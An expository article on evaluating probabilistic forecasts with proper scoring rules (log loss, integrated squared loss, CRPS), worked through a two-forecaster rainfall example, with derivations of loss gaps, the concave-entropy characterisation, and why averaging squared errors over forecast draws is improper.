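# Comparing Probabilistic Forecasts: Proper Losses, Moments and Characteristic Functions

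## The forecasts, the outcomes and the quantities used to compare them

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution for a quantity, stated before anyone observes it. A probabilistic forecast of tomorrow's rainfall gives a probability for every range of amounts, such as more than 10 millimetres, instead of a single figure such as 5 millimetres. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists weather, flood risk, renewable energy, financial risk and epidemics among the fields where such forecasts are now routine.

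Two single-number forecasts are easy to compare. If one person forecasts 5 millimetres of rain, another forecasts 9, and 12 millimetres fall, the second forecast was closer. There is no equally obvious way to measure how far a whole distribution is from a single observed value. To do this, statisticians use a function called a scoring rule, or loss, and they use theory dating back to the 1950s to decide which losses are suitable.

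### Two forecasters and one rain gauge

Suppose Ada and Ben each state a distribution every evening for the next day's rainfall in millimetres. On Monday Ada states an exponential distribution with mean 5, which is highest at zero and decreases from there. Ben states a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. On Tuesday the gauge reads 12. After a year, a newspaper editor has 365 distributions from each of them and 365 readings, and has to decide whose forecasts to print.

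Neither distribution suits rainfall perfectly. Ben's assigns about 16% probability to values below zero, and Ada's assigns none to a reading of exactly zero, though dry days are common. But the two distributions have short formulas and the same mean and variance, which makes them a useful pair.

P denotes a forecast and Q the true distribution, from which the day's rainfall is drawn. The editor never sees Q. A reading of 12 is possible under both Ada's and Ben's distributions, and Tuesday's rainfall is drawn only once. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) points out that a typical forecasting problem does not offer repeated draws from one fixed distribution to compare with one fixed forecast, because the forecast changes as new information arrives. A histogram of the year's readings does not help much either, because it shows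 the local climate, which may be very different from the distribution for a Tuesday with a storm on the way.

The editor therefore can't make the most natural comparison, which is to measure the area between Ada's curve and Q's, do the same for Ben, and prefer the forecast with the smaller area. Without Q, a usable method has to work from a stated distribution and one number.

The "true" distribution also depends on what the forecaster could have known. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) includes a simulated forecaster who knows only the overall distribution of a waiting time and forecasts a gamma distribution (a right-skewed distribution on the positive numbers) with mean and variance 6. Another forecaster knows one component of the wait and forecasts that component plus a gamma distribution with mean and variance 3. Both forecasts are ideal given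 the information each forecaster has, but the second is narrower. For simplicity, Ada and Ben read the same weather charts, so the same Q applies to both.

### Density, cumulative distribution function, moments and characteristic function

There are several ways to write a distribution, and each suggests a different way of comparing forecasts. The table gives the formulas for a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and for an exponential distribution with mean m. Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has no simple closed formula.

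| | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Density at x | exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) | exp(−x/m) / m for x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |
| Cumulative distribution function at x | Φ((x − μ)/σ) | 1 − exp(−x/m) for x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 |
| First three moments | μ, μ² + σ², μ³ + 3μσ² | m, 2m², 6m³ |
| Characteristic function at t | exp(iμt − σ²t²/2) | 1/(1 − imt) |

The **density** f(x) is a curve, and the area under it over any interval is the probability that the outcome falls in that interval. At 12 millimetres, Ada's density is 0.018 and Ben's is 0.030, so Ada gave a reading between 11.5 and 12.5 a chance of roughly 1.8%, and Ben gave it roughly 3.0%. A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. For example, an exponential distribution with mean 0.25 has density 4 at zero. When the possible outcomes can be listed, such as rain and no rain, the probability of each outcome takes the place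 of the density.

The **cumulative distribution function** F(x) is the probability of a value no greater than x. At 10 millimetres it is 0.865 for Ada and 0.841 for Ben. Every distribution on the real line has a cumulative distribution function, but not every one has a density. A realistic rainfall forecast with a 40% chance of a completely dry day has no ordinary density, because it puts 40% of its probability on the single point zero. Its cumulative distribution function jumps by 0.4 there.

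The **kth moment** of a random variable X is the expected value of its kth power, E[Xᵏ]. The first moment is the mean, and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the first. Ada's and Ben's forecasts have the same first two moments, 5 and 50, and so the same variance, 25. Their third moments are 750 and 500, respectively. Some distributions have no moments. The Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)), is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that the integral for its mean does not converge.

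The **characteristic function** is φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], where i is the square root of −1 and the frequency t is any real number. Since exp(itx) = cos(tx) + i sin(tx), the real part of φ(t) is the average of cos(tX) and the imaginary part is the average of sin(tX). At t = 0.2, Ada's characteristic function is 0.50 + 0.50i and Ben's is about 0.33 + 0.51i. Because exp(itx) always has absolute value 1, the average exists for every distribution and every t, including the Cauchy distribution, whose characteristic function is exp(−|t|). Different distributions always have different characteristic functions, though these can be equal at particular values of t. If a distribution has a density, its characteristic function is the Fourier transform of that density, up to a sign convention.

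### Losses and properness

A loss L(P, y) takes a forecast distribution P and one outcome y and returns a number, possibly infinity. Lower numbers are better. The expected loss, written L(P, Q), is the average of L(P, Y) when the outcome Y comes from Q. Bröcker and Bach describe it as the limit reached by repeatedly drawing outcomes from Q, scoring each against the same P and averaging the scores. Nobody can do this for a real day, which happens only once, but the definition lets us prove properties of a loss before using it.

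A loss is **proper** if the true distribution always has the lowest expected loss:

L(Q, Q) ≤ L(P, Q) for every P and every Q.

It is **strictly proper** if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Every wrong forecast then has a higher expected loss than the true one, whereas under a loss that is only proper, a wrong forecast can have an equal expected loss but never a lower one.

Not every reasonable-looking loss passes. Take the simpler question of whether it will rain at all, with y = 1 for rain and y = 0 for none. Let the true probability of rain be 0.3 and let the forecaster state q. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, sets two losses for this case as exercises. The absolute loss |y − q| has expected value

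0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q = 0.3 + 0.4q.

An honest forecaster who says 0.3 expects to lose 0.42, and one who rules rain out altogether expects to lose only 0.30. The absolute loss is therefore improper. With the squared loss (y − q)² the expected value is

0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21,

and the only minimum is at the truth, q = 0.3. The same algebra works for any true probability, so the squared loss is strictly proper.

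The 0.21 in that formula is the expected loss of the true distribution. It comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and no forecaster who has only this information can expect a lower loss. The remaining term, (q − 0.3)², is the loss gap, which is the expected loss of the forecast minus that of the true distribution. Many writers call it the divergence. It is never negative for a proper loss, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only when the forecast equals the true distribution. It behaves somewhat like a distance between P and Q, though swapping the two can change its value.

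A loss can be proper without being strictly proper. Bröcker and Bach give as an example the squared error of the forecast's mean, (y − mean of P)². Its expected value is the variance of Q plus the squared difference between the two means, so every forecast with the right mean has the same expected loss as Q itself. Ada's and Ben's forecasts have the same mean, so they both lose 49 on Tuesday under this loss and would tie for any gauge reading.

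Whether a loss is proper depends on which distributions are considered. The squared error of the mean is strictly proper when the only outcomes are 0 and 1, because the mean is then the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. In that case it is the same squared loss as before. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore defines properness relative to a stated class of distributions.

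### From one day to many

The editor can now compute each forecaster's average loss over the year,

(1/n) × [L(P₁, y₁) + … + L(Pₙ, yₙ)],

and prefer the lower average. This is the procedure that Waghmare and Ziegel describe for two competing daily forecasters. It does not need Q, only the stated distributions and the readings. It works although every day has a different true distribution, because on each day the expected loss is lowest for whoever states that day's Q. Someone who did so every day would have an expected total no higher than anyone else's, and over a long enough run the luck of individual days largely averages out.

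On a single day, the worse forecast can easily have the lower loss. Suppose again that the chance of rain is 0.3, and that one forecaster says 0.3 and another says 0.5. If it rains, their squared losses are 0.49 and 0.25, so the worse forecaster scores better. If it stays dry, the losses are 0.09 and 0.25. The long-run averages are 0.21 and 0.25, which rank the forecasters correctly, but a week of results could well reverse the ranking.

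Both forecasters must also forecast the same days. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores from different sets of situations confuses a forecaster's skill with how predictable the situations were. For example, someone who forecasts only the dry season may have a low average loss without being especially skilled.

The editor also cannot tell from a proper loss why a forecast fell short. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, distinguishes an information gap, where the forecaster has not gathered all the relevant information, from a reporting gap, where the stated distribution differs from the one supported by the information gathered. Under a strictly proper loss, the supported distribution is the unique best report, but the loss cannot supply the missing information.

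### Where scoring rules come from

The theory began with Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that the scoring systems of the day tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be scored by the sum of the squared errors over all the categories. With two categories, rain and no rain, this score is twice the squared loss above and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a forecast that gives probability 1 to the wrong category.

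Brier tried the score on ten actual forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. They scored 0.19, where lower is better. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another and gave a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Giving 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44, and giving 0 every time would have scored 0.60. Knowing the local frequency of rain therefore improved the score, but knowing which days would be wet improved it much more.

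In 1952, I. J. Good used the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability or density that the forecast gave to the outcome. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state properness clearly in its modern form, in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem in a letter to Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to his stated probabilities and the weather that followed, and wants a payment rule that leads the weatherman to state the probabilities he believes. A strictly proper loss does this because, given his beliefs, stating any other probabilities raises his expected loss.

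McCarthy also described the form of all proper scores for finitely many possible outcomes. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) extended the description to density forecasts, and Gneiting and Raftery later extended it to general outcomes. The word "proper" apparently dates from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast's cumulative distribution function with a step function at the outcome, appeared in 1976.

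Papers differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. Hendrickson and Buehler treat the score as a reward, as do Gneiting and Raftery, so higher is better and the true distribution maximises the expected score. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same convention. Waghmare and Ziegel report that most recent work has switched to treating the score as a penalty. The definitions above do the same, so lower is better throughout. Multiplying a score by −1 converts it from one convention to the other.

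### Whole distributions, moments or characteristic functions

The editor can choose from three methods. They can score each forecast's full distribution against each reading with a strictly proper loss. They can compare the forecasts' means, variances and perhaps higher moments with what the gauge recorded. Ada's and Ben's forecasts have the same mean and variance but different third moments. Or they can compare characteristic functions, checking each forecast's φ(t) against cos(ty) and sin(ty) for the readings y over a range of t.

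Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2019) discuss the choice between these methods in a short note in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, a paper on machine-learning methods that predict whole distributions. They argue against the popular shortcut of drawing values from the forecast and averaging their squared errors, then consider whether adding moments could repair it. They answer that telling arbitrary distributions apart from the best one would take infinitely many moments, which would lead back to the density through the characteristic function, "a detour which has more restrictive convergence assumptions". They make this argument in one sentence and do not prove it.

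## Scoring a full distribution against a single outcome

When the editor subtracts Ben's average loss from Ada's, the expected loss of the true distribution Q cancels because it is the same for both. The result is the difference between their loss gaps, plus random variation from the individual days' outcomes.

Three well-known losses for numerical outcomes are strictly proper. Write p for the density of the forecast P, F for its cumulative distribution function, and log for the natural logarithm. Then

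log loss = −log p(y),

integrated squared loss = −2p(y) + ∫ p(x)² dx,

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is a step function, equal to 0 for x below the outcome y and to 1 from y onwards. The table gives the losses of Ada's exponential distribution and Ben's normal distribution, both with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, for Tuesday's reading of 12 millimetres and for a drier day with a reading of 1.

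| | Ada, reading 12 | Ben, reading 12 | Ada, reading 1 | Ben, reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 4.01 | 3.51 | 1.81 | 2.85 |
| Integrated squared loss | 0.064 | −0.003 | −0.227 | −0.059 |
| CRPS (millimetres) | 5.41 | 4.55 | 1.69 | 2.38 |

The log loss depends only on the height of the density at the reading, which on Tuesday was 0.018 for Ada and 0.030 for Ben. The integrated squared loss also uses that height, but adds a penalty for concentrated densities, which was 0.100 for Ada and 0.056 for Ben. CRPS measures how far the forecast's cumulative distribution function is from a step from 0 to 1 at the reading, and does not use the density. As Gneiting and Raftery note, it has the same unit as the readings, and it equals the absolute error when a forecaster puts all the probability on one value. The negative entries don't matter, because the editor only compares losses with each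 other.

### The loss gap of each loss

Let q be the density of the true distribution Q. The expected log loss of P is −∫ q(x) log p(x) dx, and that of Q itself is −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx. The difference is

∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx,

which information theorists call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = p(x)/q(x) wherever q is positive gives

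∫ q log(p/q) dx ≤ ∫ (p − q) dx ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

Reversing the sign shows that the gap is at least zero. It equals zero only if p and q agree except on a set of total length zero, which makes P and Q the same distribution. This result is Gibbs' inequality, and it implies that the log loss is strictly proper.

The gap depends on which distribution is true. If rainfall follows Ada's exponential distribution and Ben forecasts his normal distribution, his gap is 3.03 − 2.61 = 0.42. If Ben's distribution is true, Ada's gap is infinite, because 16% of outcomes are negative and her density there is zero.

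A small log-loss gap also guarantees that the forecast is close to the truth. For finitely many outcomes, Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019), in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, point out that the gap is at least half the square of the summed absolute differences between the forecast and true probabilities. They call a loss with this kind of guarantee strongly proper. This bound for log loss is equivalent to Pinsker's inequality, which also holds for densities, with the area between the two curves in place of the sum.

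For the integrated squared loss, the expected loss of P is −2∫ pq dx + ∫ p² dx. Completing the square gives

∫ (p − q)² dx − ∫ q² dx.

The second term is the expected loss of Q, so the gap is the integrated squared difference between the densities. It is zero only when the densities agree everywhere except on a set of length zero. Swapping P and Q does not change the gap.

CRPS follows from the squared loss for rain and no rain. Fix a threshold x and consider the yes-or-no event that the reading is at most x. The forecast gives this event probability F(x), and its true probability is G(x), where G is the cumulative distribution function of Q. The expected squared loss for the event is

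(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

The same algebra gave (q − 0.3)² + 0.21 for a 30% chance of rain, where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7. Integrating over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS. A forecast's expected CRPS exceeds that of the true distribution by ∫ (F − G)² dx, the integrated squared difference between their cumulative distribution functions. If F and G differ at some point, they also differ on a short interval to its right, because cumulative distribution functions are right-continuous. The integral is then positive, so CRPS is strictly proper as long as the expected losses are finite.

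### Three wrong signs in a published derivation

Gressmann and colleagues state the gaps of the log loss and the integrated squared loss correctly, but their proofs contain some sign errors. In the notation used here, they print Gibbs' inequality as E[log q(Y)] ≤ E[log p(Y)], which should be reversed. As printed, it would make the true distribution the worst forecast under the log loss.

They also write the expected integrated squared loss as the squared difference plus ∫ q² dx, but the ∫ q² dx term should be subtracted, as derived above. This error does not affect their conclusion, because the term is the same for every forecast.

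The remaining error is in a constant. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log loss is

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²),

but Gressmann and colleagues subtract the second term. If every forecaster uses the same σ, the term is a shared constant and the ranking does not change, which is the case they discuss. If forecasters choose their own σ, the sign matters a great deal. With the minus sign, a forecaster could lower the loss without limit by stating an ever larger σ. For Ben's forecast on Tuesday the correct calculation is 0.98 + 2.53 = 3.51, and the printed formula gives −1.55.

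### Every proper loss comes from a concave function

The entropy of a loss is the expected loss of the true distribution, H(Q) = L(Q, Q). It measures how hard the outcome is to forecast for someone who knows Q. For the log loss it is −∫ q log q dx, the entropy Claude Shannon introduced in information theory. For the integrated squared loss it is −∫ q² dx, and for CRPS it is ∫ G(1 − G) dx.

The entropy H of any proper loss is concave, meaning that the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is never lower than the weighted average of their entropies. Properness makes H(Q) the minimum of L(P, Q) over all forecasts P. For a fixed P, the expected loss L(P, Q) is an average over Q, so it is linear in Q, and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

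Gneiting and Raftery's characterisation theorem adds the converse. It applies to regular losses, which are those whose expected loss is always finite, except that it may be plus infinity when P ≠ Q. In the loss convention, a regular loss is proper if and only if there is a concave function H such that

L(P, y) = H(P) + h(y) − ∫ h dP,

where h is a supergradient of H at P. A supergradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches H at P and lies on or above it everywhere else:

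H(Q) ≤ H(P) + ∫ h dQ − ∫ h dP for every Q.

If a loss has this form, averaging it over outcomes from Q gives the right-hand side of the inequality, so L(P, Q) ≥ H(Q) = L(Q, Q) and the loss is proper. Conversely, if L is proper, the function h(y) = L(P, y) is a supergradient of the entropy at P. Strictly proper losses correspond in the same way to strictly concave entropies. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the same argument for finitely many outcomes.

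For rain and no rain the theorem has a simple picture. Draw H as a curve over the probability p of rain, from 0 to 1, and draw the tangent line at the forecast. The height of the tangent at 1 is the loss if it rains, its height at 0 is the loss if it stays dry, and its height at the true probability is the expected loss. With H(p) = p(1 − p), the tangent at p = 0.5 is flat at 0.25. At the true probability 0.3, the curve has height 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is the gap (0.5 − 0.3)². In formulas, the two losses are

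H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) = (1 − p)² if it rains,

H(p) − pH′(p) = p² if it stays dry,

which is the squared loss again.

The theorem can also be used to build proper losses. The absolute loss for rain and no rain is improper, as shown earlier. Under it, an honest forecaster with probability p expects to lose 2p(1 − p). This function is concave, and using it as H gives a loss of 2(1 − p)² if it rains and 2p² if it does not, which is twice the squared loss. The absolute loss is improper, even though its H is concave, because its values do not lie on the tangents to H.

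For densities, a convenient choice is H(P) = ∫ f(p(x)) dx with f concave. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, give the resulting loss, which in the present notation is

f′(p(y)) + ∫ [f(p(x)) − p(x) f′(p(x))] dx.

Choosing f(u) = −u log u produces the log loss, and f(u) = −u² produces the integrated squared loss.

If H has straight segments, the loss is proper but not strictly proper. An example is the zero-one loss, which is 1 when the outcome differs from the one the forecaster called most likely, and 0 otherwise. If the probability of rain is p, the entropy of this loss is the smaller of p and 1 − p, whose graph is a triangle. The tangent is the same line for every p above one half, so a forecaster who says 60% always has the same loss as one who says 90%.

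Decisions also give rise to proper losses. Suppose a market trader can pay c, between 0 and 1, for an awning that prevents rain damage of 1, and buys it when the forecast probability of rain exceeds c. Compared with a trader who knew the weather, this one loses 1 − c on a wet day without the awning and c on a dry day with it. This loss is proper because acting on the true probability minimizes the average loss. It isn't strictly proper because many forecasts lead to the same decision.

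Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper loss for a yes-or-no event is a weighted combination of such decision problems. Weighting all costs c equally produces the squared loss. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which emphasises costs near 0 and 1, produces the log loss. The calculation for a rainy day is

∫ (1 − c) × 1/(c(1 − c)) dc, from c = p to c = 1, which equals −log p.

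Every loss gap has this tangent structure, so many natural distances between distributions cannot be loss gaps. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only φ-divergence that comes from a proper loss. The φ-divergences also include the Hellinger and total variation distances, so neither of these is the gap of a proper loss. Total variation is half the area between two density curves, the measure the editor would naturally have tried first.

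### Why only the log loss can use the density at the outcome alone

Statisticians call a loss local if it scores a forecast using only p(y), the density the forecast gave to what happened. The linear loss −p(y) is local and rewards a high density at the outcome, but it encourages overconfidence. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with two outcomes whose true probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Forecasting these probabilities gives an expected linear loss of −(1/9 + 4/9) = −5/9, while putting all the probability on the likelier outcome gives −2/3, which is lower. The extra term ∫ p² dx in the integrated squared loss removes this incentive.

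José Bernardo proved in 1979 that the log loss is essentially the only smooth local loss that is proper. The core of the argument is a calculation with a constraint. Suppose the loss is s(p(y)) for some smooth function s. A forecaster who believes Q chooses p to minimise ∫ q(x) s(p(x)) dx, subject to p having total area 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one place to another must not change the expected loss, so q(x) s′(p(x)) has the same value at every x. If the loss is proper, the minimum is at p = q, so

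q(x) s′(q(x)) = constant across x.

For any two positive numbers u and v, some density takes both values, each on its own interval, so u s′(u) = v s′(v). The product u s′(u) is therefore a constant, say −a, which gives s′(u) = −a/u and s(u) = −a log u + b. The constant a must be positive for the true density to minimize the expected loss. This is the log loss, up to scale and an added constant. If the loss may also depend directly on y, then by Bernardo's result it can include an added function of y, which is the same for every forecaster.

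The result needs more than two possible outcomes, as both *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) and *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) state. With only rain and no rain, the two probabilities are always u and 1 − u, so the argument shows only that u s′(u) = (1 − u) s′(1 − u). The squared loss s(u) = (1 − u)² satisfies this, because both sides equal −2u(1 − u). With three outcomes, any two probabilities that sum to less than 1 can occur together, and the equality must hold for every such pair, which leaves only the logarithmic loss.

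Researchers have relaxed the conditions in two ways. Parry and colleagues let the loss depend on derivatives of the density at the outcome as well as on its value. The simplest such loss, due to Aapo Hyvärinen, is

(log p)″(y) + ½ [(log p)′(y)]².

Multiplying p by a constant does not change this loss, so it works for a density whose integral is unknown. Parry and colleagues find that such losses exist when the highest derivative in the loss is of even order, but not when it is odd.

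Haghtalab and colleagues instead restrict the forecasts to calibrated ones, in which the outcomes given probability t have average true probability t. When the truth is (1/3, 2/3), only the truth itself and (1/2, 1/2) qualify. This rules out the overconfident forecast (0, 1), so even the linear loss favours the truth. Their result is of limited use to the editor, who cannot exclude uncalibrated forecasts in advance.

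### What each loss requires

| Loss | Forecast needs | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | a density, or probabilities for a list of outcomes | ∫ q log(q/p) dx |
| Integrated squared loss | a density whose square has a finite integral | ∫ (p − q)² dx |
| CRPS | a cumulative distribution function and a finite mean | ∫ (F − G)² dx |

The true distribution must meet the same conditions. Subtracting the two expected log losses also requires Q to have finite entropy. The integrated squared loss cannot be used with the density 1/(2√x) on (0, 1), for example, because the integral of its square, 1/(4x), is infinite.

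CRPS needs outcomes with a finite mean because its entropy, the integral of G(x)(1 − G(x)), is otherwise infinite. If outcomes follow the Cauchy distribution, G(x)(1 − G(x)) shrinks only like 1/(πx) for large x, so the integral diverges. Every forecast, including the true distribution, then has infinite expected CRPS. The loss is still proper because no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, but expected CRPS can't distinguish between forecasts.

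CRPS applies directly to a rainfall forecast that puts 40% of its probability on exactly zero. The log loss applies only if the evaluator treats zero separately, scoring a dry day by the probability of zero and a wet day by the density of the positive part. Gneiting and Raftery mention this approach but find it more natural to score the cumulative distribution function.

Rounded readings cause a related problem. If the gauge reports only whole tenths of a millimetre, a forecaster can place a tall, narrow spike of density on each tenth and get an extremely low log loss without knowing any more about the weather. Gneiting and Raftery report that this happened in a 2005 forecasting competition, the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. Using CRPS avoids the problem, because the spikes hardly change the cumulative distribution function. Another solution is to forecast a probability for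 each tenth.

### Forecasts that depend on other information

Ada and Ben base each evening's forecast on a weather chart. Statisticians use the term "features", written X, for information like this that is available before the outcome. A forecasting method is a rule that turns each value x of the features into a distribution Pₓ. Let Qₓ be the true distribution of the outcome on days with features x.

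If a loss is proper, the expected loss L(Pₓ, Qₓ) is smallest at Pₓ = Qₓ for each x, so forecasting Qₓ also gives the lowest average loss over all x. If the loss is strictly proper, any other method does worse, unless it differs from Qₓ only on a set of features with probability zero. Waghmare and Ziegel also state the converse, that a loss must be proper if forecasting Qₓ always minimises the overall average.

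Because the entropy is concave, more information never raises the best achievable expected loss. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a weather chart shows either a pattern with a 10% chance of rain or a pattern with a 50% chance, each on half of the days. A forecaster who ignores the chart and always says 30% has an expected squared loss of 0.21, while one who reads it correctly has (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Under the log loss, the values are 0.61 and 0.51. Both forecasters state the correct distribution given what they know, but a strictly proper loss ranks the better-informed one ahead on average.

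### A forecast with the right mean and variance but the wrong shape

Suppose a weather front will pass either shortly before or shortly after tomorrow's temperature measurement, with equal chances. The temperature's departure from its usual value then follows an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −0.8 and 0.8 and variance 0.36 each. The mixture has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A forecaster predicts a single normal distribution with the same mean and variance but a different shape. The forecast density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.290 at ±0.8, while the true density is 0.273 at 0 and 0.342 at ±0.8.

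This situation also arises in machine learning, where practitioners often train several neural networks that each forecast a normal distribution (*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules*, 2025). The natural combined forecast is the mixture of these distributions, but a common shortcut is to replace it with one normal distribution that has the same mean and variance.

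The rival's expected log loss is ½ log(2π) + ½ E[Y²] = 0.919 + 0.5 = 1.419. The entropy of the true mixture has no closed form. Michalowicz, Nichols and Bucholtz (2008), in *Calculation of Differential Entropy for a Mixed Gaussian Distribution*, write it as the entropy of one component, here 0.908, plus a correction that depends only on the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. Their table gives corrections of 0.460 for a ratio of 1.3 and 0.495 for 1.4. Interpolating gives 0.472 at 1.33, for a total entropy of 1.380. Direct numerical integration gives 1.3806, so the rival's expected loss exceeds the entropy by about 0.038.

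Every integral in the integrated squared loss has a closed form, because the integral of the product of two normal densities is a value of a normal density. Here ∫ q² dx = 0.2748, ∫ p² dx = 0.2821 and ∫ pq dx = 0.2704, so the gap is 0.2748 + 0.2821 − 2 × 0.2704 = 0.016.

The CRPS values also have closed forms, which come from rewriting CRPS in terms of average distances between forecast draws. Let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

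A(m, s) = 2sφ(m/s) + m[2Φ(m/s) − 1],

which is the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected CRPS of the truth is

¼ [A(0, √0.72) + A(1.6, √0.72)] = ¼ (0.677 + 1.619) = 0.574,

and that of the rival is

A(0.8, √1.36) − 1/√π = 1.141 − 0.564 = 0.577.

| Loss | Truth | Rival | Gap | Standard deviation of one day's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
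| Log loss | 1.381 | 1.419 | 0.038 | 0.26 |
| Integrated squared loss | −0.275 | −0.259 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| CRPS | 0.574 | 0.577 | 0.003 | 0.027 |

All three losses give the rival a higher expected loss, as strict properness guarantees. The losses have different scales, so the gaps can't be compared with each other. It is more useful to compare each gap with the day-to-day variation in the difference between the two forecasters' losses, shown in the last column. In every row that variation is between six and ten times the gap, so a single day's losses are weak evidence of which forecaster is better. If the temperature departure is exactly 0, the rival has the lower loss on all three.

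The average difference becomes more reliable over many independent days. The expected difference reaches twice the standard error of the average after about 180 days with the log loss, 275 with the integrated squared loss and 340 with CRPS.

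## Why averaging a squared error over the forecast misleads

Averaging a squared error over draws from a forecast gives an improper loss. For example, the editor could simulate a thousand values from Ada's distribution, take the squared difference between each value and the gauge reading, and average the results. This method uses draws from every part of the distribution, and it looks easier than the log loss, the integrated squared loss or CRPS, which all need a formula for the forecast or an integral.

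### The average squared error contains the forecast's variance

Let X be a draw from a forecast with mean μ and variance σ², and let y be the outcome. Writing X − y as (X − μ) + (μ − y) and squaring gives

(X − y)² = (X − μ)² + 2(X − μ)(μ − y) + (μ − y)².

The middle term averages to zero over the draws, because X − μ does. What remains is

E[(X − y)²] = σ² + (y − μ)²,

the forecast's variance plus the squared error of its mean. For Tuesday's reading of 12, Ada and Ben both get 25 + 49 = 74. Someone who had forecast "exactly 5 millimetres" would get 49.

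Averaging over outcomes as well adds the variance of the true distribution to the loss. If the truth is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the true forecast has an expected loss of 1 + 1 = 2, while the point forecast "exactly 0" has an expected loss of 1. Any point forecast less than one standard deviation from the true mean has a lower expected loss than the true forecast. For example, "exactly 0.9" has an expected loss of 0.81 + 1 = 1.81.

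The same factor of two appears in image restoration, where software reconstructs a sharp picture from a damaged one. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), Blau and Michaeli prove that a random draw from the true distribution of possible originals has exactly twice the smallest possible squared error. The average of the possible originals has the smallest error, but it may not look like a real photograph. They accept the larger error in exchange for realistic pictures, whereas a forecast editor who ranked forecasts by this error would print the wrong ones.

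### Other point losses have the same problem

Gressmann and colleagues trace the problem to Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. If a point loss ℓ(x, y) is convex in x, then

ℓ(E[X], y) ≤ E[ℓ(X, y)] for every outcome y.

Replacing a forecast by its mean therefore never increases the averaged loss, even on a single day.

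Averaging a loss over the forecast can mislead even when the loss is not convex. Let c(x) be the expected loss of the point forecast x when outcomes come from Q. The expected averaged loss of P is the average of c(X) over draws X from P, which cannot be lower than the minimum of c. A forecaster who puts all the probability where c is smallest therefore does at least as well as one who states Q.

The absolute loss for rain and no rain, |q − y|, is an example of this. Suppose a computer draws "rain" with the stated probability q and counts an error whenever the draw differs from the weather. The probability of an error is 1 − q on a wet day and q on a dry one, which is |q − y| in both cases. As shown earlier, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% minimizes the expected loss by stating a probability of 0.

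### The dispute over posterior predictive checks

Gressmann and colleagues say that some Bayesian machine-learning work validates models by averaging squared errors over draws, under the name "posterior predictive checks". They call this "logically broken", because adding a distribution to a point forecast can only worsen the score. They also reject the inference, sometimes made in machine learning, that point forecasts are enough because they score best on this criterion.

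For this usage they cite *Edward* (2016), in which Dustin Tran and colleagues describe a software library for probabilistic models. The paper is weak support, because it defines point predictions as the mean of the forecast and describes a posterior predictive check as a comparison between simulated and real data. But it also calls point-based evaluation a special case of such a check, which may have encouraged the confusion.

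The criticised formula has been used under another name. Laud and Ibrahim (1995) and Gelfand and Ghosh (1998) proposed choosing between models by the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance. Gneiting and Raftery pointed out that this criterion is not proper. *Additive Nonparametric Regression with Spatial and Network Objects* (2026) still uses it on training data, with the sum of squared errors as a measure of accuracy and the sum of variances as a measure of complexity. A model can lower the second sum just by having forecast variances that are too small. The paper also reports how often 95% intervals contain the outcomes, which would reveal this problem.

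Gressmann and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "posterior predictive check" means something different in Bayesian statistics. There, the analyst uses the data to update a distribution for the model's unknown parameters, which gives the posterior, and then simulates new datasets from the fitted model. The analyst computes a statistic, such as the maximum, for each simulated dataset and checks where the real data's statistic falls among them. An extreme position suggests that the model is wrong in that respect.

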